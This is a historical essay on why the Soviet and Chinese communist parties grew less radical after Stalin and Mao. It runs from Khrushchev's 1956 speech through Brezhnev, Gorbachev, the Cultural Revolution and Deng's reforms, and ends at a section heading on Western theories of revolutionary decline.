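In February 1956 Khrushchev, now the party's first secretary, told a closed session of the party congress that Stalin had tortured and killed thousands of loyal communists. He said very little about the peasants who had starved or the ordinary people who made up most of the dead, and he still approved of collective farming and of Stalin's victory over Trotsky and Bukharin. The omissions suited the delegates, who were officials. To them, the speech amounted to a promise that the party would not treat them as Stalin had treated their predecessors. It also embarrassed Khrushchev's rivals Vyacheslav Molotov and Lazar Kaganovich, who had signed more death lists than he had. Over the following months, travelling commissions freed most of the remaining political prisoners.

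The "secret speech" was nearly a test of Arendt's claim about the indispensable leader. Khrushchev called Stalin, whom the party had treated as infallible, a criminal, and the Soviet party went on ruling for another 35 years. But the speech helped set off revolts in Poland and Hungary, and it alarmed Mao Zedong. Bryan Caplan, an economist writing at Econlib, argues that the speech and the return of former prisoners to the party damaged the rulers' self-confidence more than anything they later learned about Western living standards. He offers no way of measuring this, but a party that has confessed to mass murder will find it harder to order more.

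In June 1957 seven of the eleven full members of the Presidium voted to remove Khrushchev. They wanted to halt his reforms and his campaign against Stalin's memory, according to *She Saved Him*, a recent article in *Europe-Asia Studies*. Khrushchev refused to go and insisted that only the much larger Central Committee could dismiss him. He had spent years filling regional party posts with his own clients, as Siegelbaum notes in *The Anti-Party Group*. The KGB and the army brought these clients to Moscow, where they voted for him.

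Stalin would probably have had the losers killed. Khrushchev sent Molotov to Mongolia as ambassador, Georgy Malenkov to run a power station in Kazakhstan and Kaganovich to a potash works in the Urals, according to the encyclopedia entry *Anti-Party Group*. Khrushchev later claimed that Kaganovich had phoned and begged him not to treat them as Stalin would have. Kaganovich lived to 97 and Molotov to 96. In *Molotov Conflict with Khrushchev*, published by Seventeen Moments in Soviet History, Molotov said in old age that the plotters had no programme and had agreed only on removing Khrushchev.

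Khrushchev lost power in October 1964 while on holiday by the Black Sea. On 12 October, while the Presidium in Moscow discussed his removal, he was speaking by radio to three cosmonauts and did not notice that his other telephones had gone dead, according to the historian Roy Medvedev's *Khrushchev in retirement* (Farquharson, 2020). Two days later the Central Committee accepted his "retirement". He reportedly told a colleague that nobody could have dreamed of asking Stalin to retire, and that ending the fear was his contribution. The party gave him a pension and a house outside Moscow, and he died of heart disease in 1971.

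Deutscher (1965), a biographer of Trotsky and Stalin, noted that political scientists had spoken of an "iron law" by which one man always replaces a committee at the top of the Soviet system. Khrushchev had given officials good reasons to break this law by removing him. They no longer feared for their lives, and they wanted their jobs to be safe too. He had split the regional party organisations into separate branches for industry and farming, so many party secretaries lost half their territory. A rule he introduced in 1961 also required at least a quarter of the Central Committee to lose their seats at every regular election. That week, NZPA-Reuter's *Revaluing Khrushchev* reported that *Pravda*, the party newspaper, had hinted that his faults were "harebrained scheming" and hasty decisions.

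Friedrich and Brzezinski were right in the limited sense that one man came to dominate again. Leonid Brezhnev, who was 57 when he replaced Khrushchev, collected medals and titles and allowed a modest cult of himself. But he stayed in power by letting other officials keep their posts, and nobody had to fear him as Stalin's officials had feared Stalin. Arendt had changed her mind by 1957 or 1958, when she thought the Soviet Union had been undergoing "detotalitarianization" since Stalin's death, according to Partisan Review (1995), which finds the reversal breathtaking. The reversal is less contradictory than it looks, because she had made terror the essence of totalitarian rule, so a Soviet Union without mass terror was by definition no longer totalitarian. That definition saves her theory, but it leaves the theory unable to predict whether any particular regime will keep its terror going.

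### Stability of cadres

Brezhnev's slogan for personnel was "stability of cadres", meaning that officials could expect to keep their posts, and the party dropped Khrushchev's rotation rule in 1966. Most of the Central Committee elected in 1934 had died in Stalin's purges. About half the full members kept their seats in 1961, and roughly four-fifths or more did under Brezhnev.

With so little turnover, the average age of full Politburo members rose from about 58 in 1966 to about 70 in 1981. Three general secretaries then died in 28 months: Brezhnev at 75, Yuri Andropov at 69 and Konstantin Chernenko at 73.

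Political prosecutions became rare by Soviet standards. FPRI gives 3.8 million arrests for political crimes between 1931 and 1953, an average of more than 160,000 a year. The KGB later counted roughly 8,000 convictions for anti-Soviet agitation and slander in the three decades after 1956, or fewer than 300 a year. More than 40 per cent were in 1957 and 1958, after the Hungarian uprising had frightened Khrushchev's government. The two counts cover different offences, and the later one leaves out people jailed on pretexts such as "hooliganism", but no plausible correction would close a gap of that size.

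From 1967 to 1974 the KGB called in more than 120,000 people for "prophylactic" talks, in which an officer told them he knew what they had been saying and warned them what might happen to their jobs or their children's education. One talk was enough for most of them. Levitsky and Way think this kind of low-intensity repression outlives a regime's founders. It worked partly because people remembered what the same police had done before 1953.

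### Tanks, churches and hospitals

Khrushchev's government sent tanks into Budapest in November 1956, nine months after the secret speech. It had decided to let Hungary go its own way, but changed its mind a day later when the new Hungarian government, led by Imre Nagy, seemed about to leave the Soviet bloc. The fighting killed about 2,500 Hungarians, and the Soviet-backed government that replaced Nagy's hanged him in 1958. At home, soldiers fired on striking workers in the southern city of Novocherkassk in 1962 and killed more than twenty. The courts sentenced seven of the strikers to death.

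Khrushchev was more radical on religion than Stalin had been in his last ten years. Stalin had let thousands of churches reopen during the war because he wanted the clergy's help in rallying the country. Between 1958 and the mid-1960s, the state cut the number of working Orthodox parishes from about 13,400 to about 7,500. Khrushchev seems to have done this simply because he believed that religion should disappear and that it was taking too long. No foreign threat or shortage of money required the closures.

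The party programme of 1961 shows the same confidence. It promised to overtake American output per head by 1970 and to have built communism "in the main" by 1980, with free housing, free public transport and free meals at work. Leaders who didn't believe these promises would probably not have attached dates that let citizens check them. Brezhnev's ideologists later announced that the country had reached a long stage called "developed socialism", which put off communism indefinitely. The party left the dates out of a new version of the programme in 1986.

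Brezhnev mostly gave up the ambition to remake Soviet people but kept the means of silencing them. Soviet psychiatrists used a diagnosis called "sluggish schizophrenia", whose symptoms could include stubbornness and "reformist delusions". Courts sent dissidents who received it to locked hospitals for as long as the doctors saw fit, which suited a government that wanted to avoid trials. Pyotr Grigorenko, a general who had criticised the party, spent more than five years in these hospitals.

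Terror declined quickly after 1953, but the ambition to remake society revived under Khrushchev and faded only after 1964. This sequence is hard to explain if moderation is a single process. Khrushchev wanted both to empty the camps and to finish the revolution, and he saw no conflict between the two.

### The new class

Milovan Djilas helped lead the communist revolution in Yugoslavia and was one of Marshal Tito's closest colleagues until the party expelled him from its leadership in 1954. His book *The New Class* was published in New York in 1957, while he was in a Yugoslav prison. He argued that communist officials had become a class of owners. Factories and land legally belonged to the nation, but only party officials could use them, enjoy their benefits and decide what happened to them, which is what ownership means. They held this property together, through their posts, so an official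 who lost his post lost his share.

Trotsky had stopped short of calling the bureaucracy a class because it held no legal title and could not leave its position to its children. Djilas thought Trotsky took the law too seriously. Djilas's account also explained the timing of the change after Stalin. He argued that a new class first needs a tyrant to destroy its rivals and build up its wealth. Once established, it wants to live quietly and begins to need protection from the tyrant himself. This describes the mood of 1953 and 1964 well, but it does not explain why the class put up with Stalin for so long. His control of the police explains that better.

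The privileges of Soviet officials are well documented. High officials shopped in unmarked stores, used separate clinics and sanatoria, and had state cars and country houses. Their wealth was modest by the standards of rich Westerners, but ordinary wages could not buy it. Regional party bosses went further. Francis Fukuyama, in The National Interest's *The Modernizing Imperative*, describes how Sharaf Rashidov, the party chief of Uzbekistan and a friend of Brezhnev, came to control most party appointments in his republic and grew rich from a corrupt cotton business that Moscow tolerated but did not run. Moscow paid for large quantities of cotton that his officials reported but nobody had grown. Fukuyama also cites estimates that put the informal economy at up to a quarter of Soviet output.

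He traces this loss of control to the end of terror. Once a factory director no longer risked prison or death for missing his target, the centre had to bribe or coax him. That is close to what Moore's theory implied. A.S., Moore's socialist reviewer, had objected in advance that the rulers could not give up terror, because they had no other way to discipline managers short of letting workers control production. Both were partly right, since the rulers did give up terror but lost discipline as a result. Moore had expected the engineers to benefit, but much of the gain went to people like Rashidov. The result looks more like the stagnant, traditional outcome that Moore had thought less likely than rule by engineers.

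### What the leaders believed

Stephen Kotkin, an American historian and biographer of Stalin, argues that many of the men who ran this system still believed in communism. He reports that the Soviet archives opened in the 1990s show leaders talking in private much as they did in public, about class enemies, imperialists and the building of socialism. Some scholars had expected the secret papers to show them talking frankly about power and laughing at the doctrine.

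This is good evidence that doctrine shaped how leaders saw the world. If Marxism had been only for the masses, they could have dropped it when planning among themselves. It is weaker evidence that they believed the doctrine, because rivals could use any doubt voiced in a Politburo meeting against the speaker. Kotkin's best material also comes from Stalin's time. Brezhnev's niece later wrote that, within the family, he had dismissed talk of communism as a story to give the people something to believe in after the church and the tsar had gone. Her memoir is second-hand, but he had less reason to feign belief among family.

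Alexei Yurchak, an anthropologist who grew up in Leningrad, studied people of much lower rank. His *Everything Was Forever, Until It Was No More* (2006) uses interviews, letters and diaries to describe the Communist youth league, the Komsomol, in the 1970s and 1980s. Members at meetings raised their hands for every resolution without listening, and some read novels until the vote. Local secretaries wrote speeches by copying paragraphs from older speeches.

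Yurchak connects this to Stalin's death. Stalin had the final say on doctrine and could declare that last year's phrase was now an error. After him nobody had the authority to say what the words meant, so it was safest to repeat earlier wording exactly, and official language became fixed in set phrases. Observers could learn little about a person's opinions from their taking part in the ritual. Many of the people who did so sincerely valued education, equality and helping others, and thought of these as socialist values, so Yurchak rejects the idea that everyone was secretly a dissident or a cynic.

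Kotkin wrote mainly about rulers and Yurchak about young people at the bottom of the official hierarchy, so their accounts conflict less than they seem to. If both are right, Soviet leaders still thought in terms of the doctrine after the lower ranks had turned it into a formality. A leader who took the doctrine seriously would then find few people under him willing to risk anything for it.

### Gorbachev, and the officials who took the assets

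Mikhail Gorbachev became general secretary in March 1985, at 54. He was the first Soviet leader whose whole career came after Stalin's death, and he had been a young official when the party circulated Khrushchev's speech. Both his grandfathers had been arrested in the 1930s. He believed in socialism and thought that Stalin had ruined a system that honest reform could repair. His aides recalled him reading Lenin for guidance, especially the late writings on cooperatives from the New Economic Policy period.

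Gorbachev began with conventional measures, investing more in machinery, tightening discipline and campaigning against alcohol. When these failed, he blamed officials for obstructing him and looked for ways to put pressure on them from below. He relaxed censorship, let newspapers expose corruption and Stalin's crimes, gave factory managers more freedom in 1987 and allowed private cooperatives in 1988. In 1989 he held the first partly competitive national elections in seventy years, in which more than thirty regional party chiefs lost. In March 1990 he had the party's guaranteed monopoly of power removed from the constitution.

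A self-interested ruler would presumably have stopped well before that point. Gorbachev kept going because he thought a freer party would win people's trust, and even after hardliners tried to overthrow him in August 1991, he returned to Moscow talking about renewing the party. So sincere belief in a doctrine does not by itself make a ruler dangerous. An ideologue is also ready to sacrifice large numbers of lives for his cause, and Gorbachev was not. Soviet troops killed civilians in Tbilisi, Baku and Vilnius between 1989 and 1991, but he repeatedly held back from using force on the scale that might have saved the system.

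The Central Committee had removed Khrushchev in 1964, and Gorbachev took that as a warning. In April 1989 he persuaded 74 of its full members to retire at once, and a year later he took a new post as president, which the Committee could not take away. Fukuyama thinks the hardliners were also much weaker than in 1964. He writes in The National Interest that the people in the party, army and police whose job was to protect the old system no longer had the skill or the drive to do it. He cites Yegor Ligachev, a Politburo member, who said that nobody on the Politburo even considered intervening in East Germany in 1989. The plotters of August 1991 cut the telephones at Gorbachev's holiday home, as their predecessors had cut Khrushchev's. But they hesitated to shoot, the KGB's special forces would not storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed in three days.

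By then, many officials were taking state assets for themselves instead of defending the party. In *Stealing the State* (1998), the American political scientist Steven Solnick compares this to a bank run. Soviet officials had always controlled assets on behalf of superiors who could punish them for theft, but Gorbachev's reforms blurred the rules and weakened those superiors. Once a few officials had taken what they controlled and gone unpunished, even loyal officials had reason to hurry, because anyone who waited might find nothing left.

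Solnick's clearest case is the Komsomol. Soviet factories held much of their money as bookkeeping credits that they could not withdraw as cash. From 1987 the Komsomol's local branches could set up "youth science and technology centres", which could turn those credits into cash for a fee. Mikhail Khodorkovsky, later the richest man in Russia, started his bank this way. Ministries did something similar on a larger scale, and in 1989 the gas ministry turned itself into the company Gazprom. Olga Kryshtanovskaya and Stephen White (1996) found that about three-fifths of Russia's new business elite had come from the nomenklatura.

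Djilas had explained why officials might want to do this. They lost the property that came with a post when they lost the post, but they could leave private property to their children. Yet they began taking property on a large scale only after Gorbachev had loosened the rules, so their greed better explains why so few of them defended the Soviet state in 1991 than why reform began.

### Which pressures fit the dates

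The ruler's death is the explanation that best fits the first stage of Soviet moderation. Plans to empty the camps had existed since at least 1951, and officials had feared purges since the 1930s, but neither led to change until Stalin died in March 1953. The change then took three weeks. A ruler's death is not enough by itself, as the aftermath of Lenin's had shown. It mattered in 1953 because so many of the surviving officials wanted to stop being afraid. Their wish for safety also explains the arrest of Beria, the gentle treatment of the losers in 1957 and the way Khrushchev was removed. Their wish for comfort became the stronger motive after 1964, when their lives were no longer in danger.

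Economic need has a much poorer record as a cause of moderation. It helped decide which prisoners left the camps first, but Brezhnev's government did almost nothing when the economy slowed badly from the early 1970s. American intelligence estimates put growth at about 5 per cent a year in the 1960s and about 2 per cent by the early 1980s. A 1965 reform that gave factories more say over their plans had faded within a few years, because ministries resented it and high oil prices soon made change seem unnecessary. The slowdown lasted fifteen years before anyone acted on it, which suggests that economic trouble may give a new leader a reason to reform but does not force a sitting leader to do so.

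Rivalry with the West both encouraged and hindered moderation. It protected the sciences that the military needed. In 1949 the authorities cancelled a conference meant to purge physics of "idealist" theories such as relativity, reportedly because the scientists building the atomic bomb objected. Biologists had no comparable military project to protect them, and Trofim Lysenko, who rejected genetics with the support of Stalin and then Khrushchev, dominated the field until Khrushchev fell in 1964. The rivalry also led the state to maintain an enormous army and gave every Soviet leader an excuse for secrecy and discipline. But by the 1980s, the Soviet Union's growing lag in electronics helped Gorbachev argue for reform.

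Loss of belief was too slow to explain what happened in 1953 or 1956. Many party members wept for Stalin in 1953 and could hardly take in what Khrushchev told them in 1956. Loss of belief explains far more about 1989 to 1991, when the party had millions of members but almost nobody came out to defend it.

Generational change is the most misleading of the seven in the Soviet case. Stalin had already replaced the founders by 1939, and the young men he promoted to replace the dead, Brezhnev among them, ruled until the 1980s. Their careers had benefited from the terror, but they later helped to end it. The next real generational change did not come until Gorbachev, because Brezhnev's promise of stability had kept younger people out of the top posts for twenty years.

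Even then, the result depended on the health of a few old men. Fukuyama thinks that if Andropov or Chernenko had been younger or fitter, Gorbachev's reforms would most likely never have happened, though he allows that a healthy Andropov might only have delayed the collapse by about ten years. Andropov had run the KGB for fifteen years. When he became leader at 68, he tried to fix the economy partly by sending police into shops and bathhouses to catch people who should have been at work. His kidneys failed within months, and he governed from a hospital bed for most of the time he had left.

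## 1956 to 2012: Mao's effort to prevent moderation, and China after him

Mao Zedong thought the revolution was dying in the Soviet Union, and he spent most of his last twenty years trying to prevent the same thing in China. Khrushchev's secret speech of 1956 also alarmed him personally, because it showed that his own successors could call him a criminal after his death, as Stalin's had done within three years.

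Mao also grew more radical in office. In 1949, when he was 55, he expected private business and family farms to last for many years. By 1955 he was mocking colleagues who wanted to collectivise slowly, comparing them to women tottering on bound feet, and by the end of 1956 nearly all peasants had joined a cooperative. In 1958 he launched the Great Leap Forward, which merged the farms into huge communes and set impossible targets for grain and steel. Officials exaggerated their harvests, and the state took its share of the grain based on the reported figures. Most estimates of deaths in the famine that followed range from 15 to 45 million.

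The famine forced a retreat. Liu Shaoqi, the head of state and Mao's expected successor, managed it with Deng Xiaoping, the party's general secretary, cutting the targets and letting some regions hand plots back to families. According to Liu's widow and son, Mao confronted Liu in July 1962, asking why Liu had not resisted dividing up the land and what would happen after Mao died. They were hardly neutral witnesses, but within weeks Mao had stopped household farming and told the party never to forget class struggle, which fits their account.

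### Fountain pens and neckties

*On Khrushchov's Phoney Communism and Its Historical Lessons for the World*, published by People's Daily and Red Flag in July 1964, gave Mao's explanation of what had gone wrong in the Soviet Union. Party writers drafted the polemic under his supervision and took much of their evidence from Soviet newspapers. The managers of a Leningrad arms plant had made fountain pens on the side and pocketed 1.2 million old roubles in three years. A factory manager in Kharkov owned 176 neckties. In Kirghizia a gang of more than forty people, including a vice-minister and the head of the republic's planning commission, had taken over two factories and stolen more than 30 million roubles.

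The writers concluded that a "privileged stratum" of officials now ruled the country. Trotsky and Djilas had argued much the same, but the Chinese writers blamed Khrushchev and largely excused Stalin. They did fault Stalin for thinking that only a foreign invasion could restore capitalism, and argued that the decay of the party's own leaders could also restore it. Their evidence was weaker than their conclusion. It showed that many Soviet managers were corrupt, but the newspapers reported these cases because Khrushchev's government was prosecuting them. In 1961 his government had made large-scale embezzlement a capital crime.

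Mao (1964) sets out his remedies in fifteen points in the second half of the polemic, *Refutation of the So-Called Party of the Entire People*. Officials should do regular manual labour, and army officers should serve spells as common soldiers. The state should pay no high salaries and should narrow the gap between officials' incomes and everyone else's. The party should keep repeating its mass campaigns, because the struggle against capitalism would last one to several centuries. It should also train "millions of successors" and test them in those campaigns, since Western governments were pinning their hopes on the third or fourth generation of Chinese communists.

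Mao and his opponents agreed that comfort makes revolutionaries more moderate, though only his opponents welcomed it. The polemic quotes the British prime minister, Alec Douglas-Home, who had said that spring that "fat and comfortable Communists are better than lean and hungry Communists." Mao had identified several of the seven pressures to moderate, including officials' wish for comfort, the priority of economic growth, the loss of belief and the arrival of a new generation, but he left out officials' wish for safety. He used fear as one way to prevent moderation, so he did not ask what frightened officials would do once he could no longer frighten them.

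### The Cultural Revolution as a preventive measure

In May 1966 a party circular warned that people like Khrushchev were "nestling beside us" and training to take over. That summer Mao, 72, encouraged students to rebel against teachers, officials and the party itself. The students called themselves Red Guards, and about eleven million of them came to Beijing to see him at eight mass rallies. The police had orders not to interfere. In Beijing alone, Red Guards killed more than 1,700 people in August and September.

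Mao aimed the campaign mainly at officials. Fewer than a third of the old Central Committee's members kept their seats at the 1969 party congress. Liu, whom the press called "China's Khrushchev", died in custody that November, sick and badly neglected. Deng went to work in a tractor repair plant in the south. His eldest son fell from a window while in Red Guard custody and never walked again.

Historians disagree about whether Mao did this to save the revolution or to recover power he had lost after the famine. The second motive was surely present, because Liu had blamed the disaster on human error, and everyone knew he meant Mao's. But Mao could have removed Liu with far less upheaval, since Liu had no army and never organised any resistance. A ruler who only wanted obedience would have used the police, as Stalin did, and would not have invited teenagers to wreck the party through which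 he ruled. Mao had also published his reasons two years earlier. Joseph Torigian, an American historian of communist politics, distrusts the usual picture of two camps with rival programmes. People believe in this "two-line struggle", he said in Democracy Paradox's *Deng Xiaoping is Not Who You Think He is* (2023), because it is the story the Chinese themselves tell.

By 1967 rival groups of rebels were fighting in the streets, some with weapons taken from the army. Mao sent in soldiers to restore order, and from 1968 he sent the students to the countryside, about 17 million by 1980. Most of the killing happened in this later phase. The sociologist Andrew Walder (2014) studied more than 2,200 county and city histories and found that soldiers, militia and local authorities caused far more deaths than the Red Guards.

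Walder put the death toll between 1.1 million and 1.6 million. The 1980 indictment of Mao's closest allies listed about 34,800 deaths from persecution, but that figure covers only the cases in the indictment. The Hong Kong press attributed a figure of 20 million, which nobody has documented, to Ye Jianying, one of the country's senior marshals. Walder's estimate is better grounded, though he had to correct for deaths that local histories, approved by party committees, often left out. Mao's political killings, like Stalin's, peaked years before he died.

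Mao's search for a worthy heir went no better. Lin Biao, the defence minister, followed Liu, and the party constitution of 1969 named him as successor. He died in a plane crash in Mongolia in 1971 while fleeing China. Mao then promoted Wang Hongwen, a young security officer from a Shanghai cotton mill, but lost confidence in him. In November 1974 Mao discussed the other old leaders' ailments with his premier, Zhou Enlai, who was himself dying of cancer. *Prestige, Manipulation, and Coercion* (Torigian 2022) reports that by September 1975 Mao was saying openly that China had a "leadership crisis". His last choice was Hua Guofeng, a provincial official little known outside the party.

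### How radical were the radicals in 1976?

Torigian used memoirs, internal speeches and party documents to test the usual account of what followed, in which reformers defeated radicals. He found that the radicals had almost no programme of their own. They were the four people Mao had called the "Gang of Four": his wife Jiang Qing, Wang Hongwen, and two writers from Shanghai, Zhang Chunqiao and Yao Wenyuan.

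Zhang was famous for a 1975 article on the dangers of wages and markets. After it appeared, he asked colleagues in Shanghai what it would cost to give people food and clothing instead of salaries. They told him it would cost several times as much, and he dropped the idea. Yao told the editors of the party's theoretical journal not to bring up abolishing trade in goods. Jiang courted several of the old generals, though she might have been expected to want revenge on them. She told one, whom the party had purged and then restored, that his suffering had made him stronger.

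Mao had become less ambitious too. He told the Danish prime minister in October 1974 that, apart from ownership, China did not differ much from the old society. He approved large imports of foreign equipment and let many purged officials return, including Deng. But he wouldn't let anyone call the Cultural Revolution a mistake. When Deng declined to write a history endorsing it, Mao turned against him again. In April 1976, after crowds in Tiananmen Square had mourned Zhou Enlai and denounced the radicals, Mao removed Deng from all his posts.

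So China had begun to moderate in practice while Mao was alive, although he still defended the doctrine and decided who could be punished for doubting it. This weakens any explanation that attributes all of the moderation to his death. But Deng's second fall suggests that the change could not have gone very far under Mao.

### Twenty-seven days

Mao died on 9 September 1976. On the evening of 6 October, Hua and Ye called Wang, Zhang and Yao to a meeting in the leadership compound, and men from Mao's own bodyguard unit seized them as they arrived. Others arrested Jiang at her residence. The plotters had ruled out a vote in the Central Committee because the four had too many supporters on it. Beria's colleagues had also used a meeting to arrest him in 1953.

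Torigian uses these cases to compare two theories of how dictatorships choose their leaders. In what he calls the economic model, contenders offer policies and favours to a defined group, the best offer wins, and soldiers and police carry out the result. In the authority model, the rules are too vague for such a contest, so a contender wins through prestige, damaging information about rivals and skill in choosing which body decides. The army and police can also influence the outcome by choosing whose orders to follow.

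The fall of the four fits the second model better. Wang Dongxing, who commanded the bodyguards, said that November that the four had no prestige and had created a huge number of grievances. They had done little of note before 1949, in a party that ranked people by their part in the wars, and many officials blamed them for the years they had spent in prison or on farms. Nobody announced a change of course. Hua told the party not to reject the Cultural Revolution, and propaganda workers were told that the four had really been extreme rightists. Ye rated the Cultural Revolution 100 per cent good. When Deng returned to office in July 1977, he said that without it he would have let Liu Shaoqi lead him by the nose.

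These statements are less convincing than the rest of Torigian's evidence because they show what a leader could safely say in 1977, not what he privately hoped to do. Hua owed his position to Mao and could not easily attack him, and Deng needed Hua's consent to return to office.

Hua's own defeat took longer. On 1 August 1977, when Deng had been back at work for less than a month, a giant portrait of him appeared on the stage at a celebration of the army's founding, and the whole crowd stood to applaud. The party leadership called the display a serious political incident, but staff officers laughed at the reprimand. Deng had been a political commissar in some of the largest battles of the civil war, and Hua had no comparable military record.

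In Kuo's interview *Elite Power Struggles After Stalin and Mao* (2022), Torigian rejects the common view that Hua was a dogmatist who obstructed reform. He says Hua backed the main early reforms and wanted to share power with the older leaders. Deng did not, and he bent the party's rules when they hindered him and relied on his personal hold over the army. Hua gave up the premiership in 1980 and the party chairmanship in 1981. He kept a seat on the Central Committee until 2002 and died of illness in 2008.

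If Torigian is right, China could moderate without a reformist faction winning, because most of the leadership already wanted to change course. He quotes the Chinese historian Xiao Donglian, who thinks anyone in power at that point would have had to look for a new path to development. Still, it mattered that Deng won, because his standing with the army and the veterans later let him push market reforms past colleagues who would probably have blocked Hua.

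### From Mao's word to the harvest

In February 1977 the main party newspapers promised to uphold whatever Mao decided and follow whatever he instructed. On 11 May 1978 the *Guangming Daily* published an article titled "Practice Is the Sole Criterion for Testing Truth". Any Marxist could agree with that principle, and it let officials judge a policy by its results rather than by whether Mao had approved it. Deng supported the article, provincial leaders endorsed it one after another, and Hua's side could no longer rely on Mao's approval, its best argument.

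Reform officially began with the Central Committee meeting of December 1978, but Torigian finds that the leaders' ideas about it were still "extremely murky" then. Their draft rules on farming continued to forbid dividing land among households. Around the same time, farmers from eighteen households in Xiaogang, a village in Anhui province that had lost many people in the famine, secretly divided their land anyway. They promised to raise the children of anyone who went to prison for it. The provincial party chief, Wan Li, protected such experiments, and Deng endorsed them in 1980.

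The arrangement let a family farm its own plot and keep whatever remained after meeting a quota. It covered about 1 per cent of farm teams in 1979, 45 per cent in 1981 and 98 per cent in 1983, according to the economist Justin Yifu Lin (1992). He attributes roughly half of the growth in crop output between 1978 and 1984 to the arrangement.

The party was also clearing its victims. By 1980 it had withdrawn almost all of the roughly 550,000 "rightist" labels it had given people in 1957 and 1958, and it restored large numbers of purged officials to their posts. In June 1981 it formally resolved that the Cultural Revolution was the worst setback since 1949 and that Mao was chiefly responsible, but that his achievements outweighed his errors. About 4,000 officials had discussed a draft, and some wanted harsher language, but Deng refused. He believed that discrediting Mao would also discredit the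 party, and in 1980 he had told the Italian journalist Oriana Fallaci that the party would not do to Mao what Khrushchev had done to Stalin.

New rules in 1982 set retirement ages of 65 for ministers and provincial party chiefs and 60 for their deputies. A new constitution limited the president and the premier to two consecutive five-year terms, but set no limit for the posts that carry real power, head of the party and chairman of its military commission. Deng, then 77, kept the military post until 1989. The elderly reformer Li Rui called him "half a Mao Zedong". In a story Torigian tells from these years, Chen Yun, another veteran, asked the party's general secretary, Zhao Ziyang, why the top committee never met. Zhao replied that he was only a "secretary" and that Chen should ask Deng.

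Still, younger leaders slowly began to follow the rules. Jiang Zemin gave up the party leadership in 2002 but kept control of the army for two more years. Hu Jintao handed over both in November 2012. His successor, Xi Jinping, later had the presidential term limit abolished.

The party's policy on businesspeople also changed unevenly. In 1989 it barred private employers from joining, after some had supported that year's protests. Jiang proposed admitting them in July 2001, and the party changed its constitution to allow this the following year. By then the ban had little effect, because many officials and party members had gone into business or bought the state firms they managed. In official surveys, about one in eight private business owners were party members in 1993, and about one in three were a decade later.

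### What the reformers would not give up

In March 1979 Deng listed four principles that nobody was allowed to question, including the leadership of the Communist Party. That autumn a court sentenced Wei Jingsheng, an electrician who had put up a poster calling for democracy, to fifteen years in prison. In 2009 another court sentenced the writer Liu Xiaobo to eleven years for helping to draft a petition that made a similar demand.

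In the spring of 1989, Deng, who no longer sat on any of the party's top civilian committees, decided to send the army against the protesters in Beijing. The commander of one of the main units, Xu Qinxian, refused to lead it into the city and went to prison. Other generals obeyed. On the night of 3 June and in the days that followed, soldiers killed civilians along the roads to Tiananmen Square. The government put the death toll at about 300, including soldiers, while most outside estimates range from several hundred to about 3,000. Zhao, who had opposed the use of force, spent his remaining fifteen years under house arrest.

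Party conservatives then tried to slow the market reforms as well. Early in 1992 Deng, who was 87 and held no office, toured the south and publicly demanded faster growth. That October the party officially adopted a "socialist market economy". Deng had both ordered the shooting and rescued the reforms, and nothing suggests that he saw a contradiction.

The birth-control campaign is evidence that China did not simply become less ambitious after Mao. The number of children per woman had already fallen from almost six in 1970 to fewer than three in 1978. The leaders nevertheless decided around 1980 to limit most couples to one child, partly because of population models by Song Jian, a missile scientist. In 1983 alone, doctors carried out more than 20 million sterilisations and 14 million abortions, many of them forced. The party did this while it was giving families back control of their fields.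 Its leaders no longer wanted permanent class struggle, but they were still willing to force a plan for society, now taken from engineers, on hundreds of millions of people.

### Who still believes?

In *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, David Althaus and his co-authors guess that 5 to 25 per cent of party members are true believers. One weakness of this guess is its reliance on a question about feng shui. Another is that they cite no survey of Chinese communists' support for violence, the kind of evidence they mostly used for other movements. The guess is therefore of little use for judging how many members would kill or suffer for the doctrine.

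Research on why people join the Communist Party provides a little more evidence. Stanley Rosen, a political scientist who has collected Chinese surveys for decades, found that many students joined for the sake of their careers, as one would expect when membership helps with jobs and promotion. But people who join for their careers may also believe what the Party teaches, or come to believe it later. People also have reason to be careful when answering surveys in a one-party state.

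Senior leaders could keep their faith even after the regime treated them terribly. Mao purged Xi Zhongxun, Xi Jinping's father, in 1962, and the elder Xi spent most of the next sixteen years in detention, exile or obscurity. Torigian told Kuo that Xi Zhongxun wanted safeguards against another strongman but kept a deep emotional commitment to Mao. Xi Zhongxun and Chen Yun never directly challenged Deng. Torigian attributes this to fear of renewed chaos, a habit of obeying the leader, a taboo against factions, and Deng's prestige and hold on the army. Some of these men may have stopped believing in communes and class struggle but kept their full faith in the party.

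### The same remedy in 1962 and 1979

Household farming is the closest thing to an experiment on what moderated China. In 1961 Anhui let families farm their own plots, and according to some Chinese estimates, about a fifth of the country's rural households were doing something similar by the following summer. In July 1962 Deng defended the practice by saying that a cat's colour does not matter if it catches mice. Mao stopped it that autumn. When Anhui's farmers tried again in 1978, Deng was again in favour, and the practice spread to the whole country in five years.

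The biggest change by 1979 was that Mao had died. Economic need cannot explain the difference, since it was far greater in 1962, just after millions had starved, and neither can a change in Deng's opinions. The comparison is imperfect, because by 1979 the leaders had seen another decade and a half of poor results, and nearby Japan, Taiwan and South Korea had grown rich. But it suggests that even when the need was great, sensible officials achieved little while Mao could overrule them.

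Once officials were free to act, their wish for safety shaped what they did. Stalin's accomplices had ended the terror in Moscow, but in Beijing many of its victims ended it, because Mao had humiliated hundreds of thousands of experienced officials and left most of them alive. His attempt to prevent moderation had created support for it among these officials. After 1976 no top leader died for losing a political fight.

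Generational change, which worried Mao most, hardly mattered at first. He had spent years preparing young people to resist the temptations of the third generation, but the main threat to his programme came from the founders. Deng and Chen Yun, born in 1904 and 1905, had both joined the party in the 1920s. The founders dismantled the communes, and they also ordered the killings of 1989.

Rivalry with the Soviet Union had pushed China both toward and away from radicalism. Mao's quarrel with Moscow over who was the true Marxist encouraged his radicalism in the 1960s. After Soviet and Chinese troops fought on the border in 1969, fear of invasion led him to receive US President Richard Nixon in 1972, which opened the way to Western technology.

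Officials had little private property to protect in 1978, so greed cannot explain why reform began, but once they were profiting from the new economy, greed gave them a reason to keep it. In 1964 Mao's writers had thought 176 neckties worth mentioning, but in October 2012 *The New York Times* traced assets worth at least $2.7 billion to relatives of the premier, Wen Jiabao. His family's lawyers disputed the report.

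## 1967 to 1996: explanations of why ruling revolutionary parties lose their zeal

Western scholars were slow to explain the kind of change Mao was trying to prevent. As late as 1970 the economist Alexander Eckstein complained in *Economic Development and Political Change in Communist Systems* that theory lagged behind reality. Until a few years earlier, he wrote, his colleagues had treated all communist states as much the same and thought them unlikely to be transformed. Weber and Brinton offered some help, but they had written about disciples who need an income and citizens who grow tired, not about a party that had held power for decades, ran a whole economy and still promised to remake the world.

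### Tucker: success and new leaders

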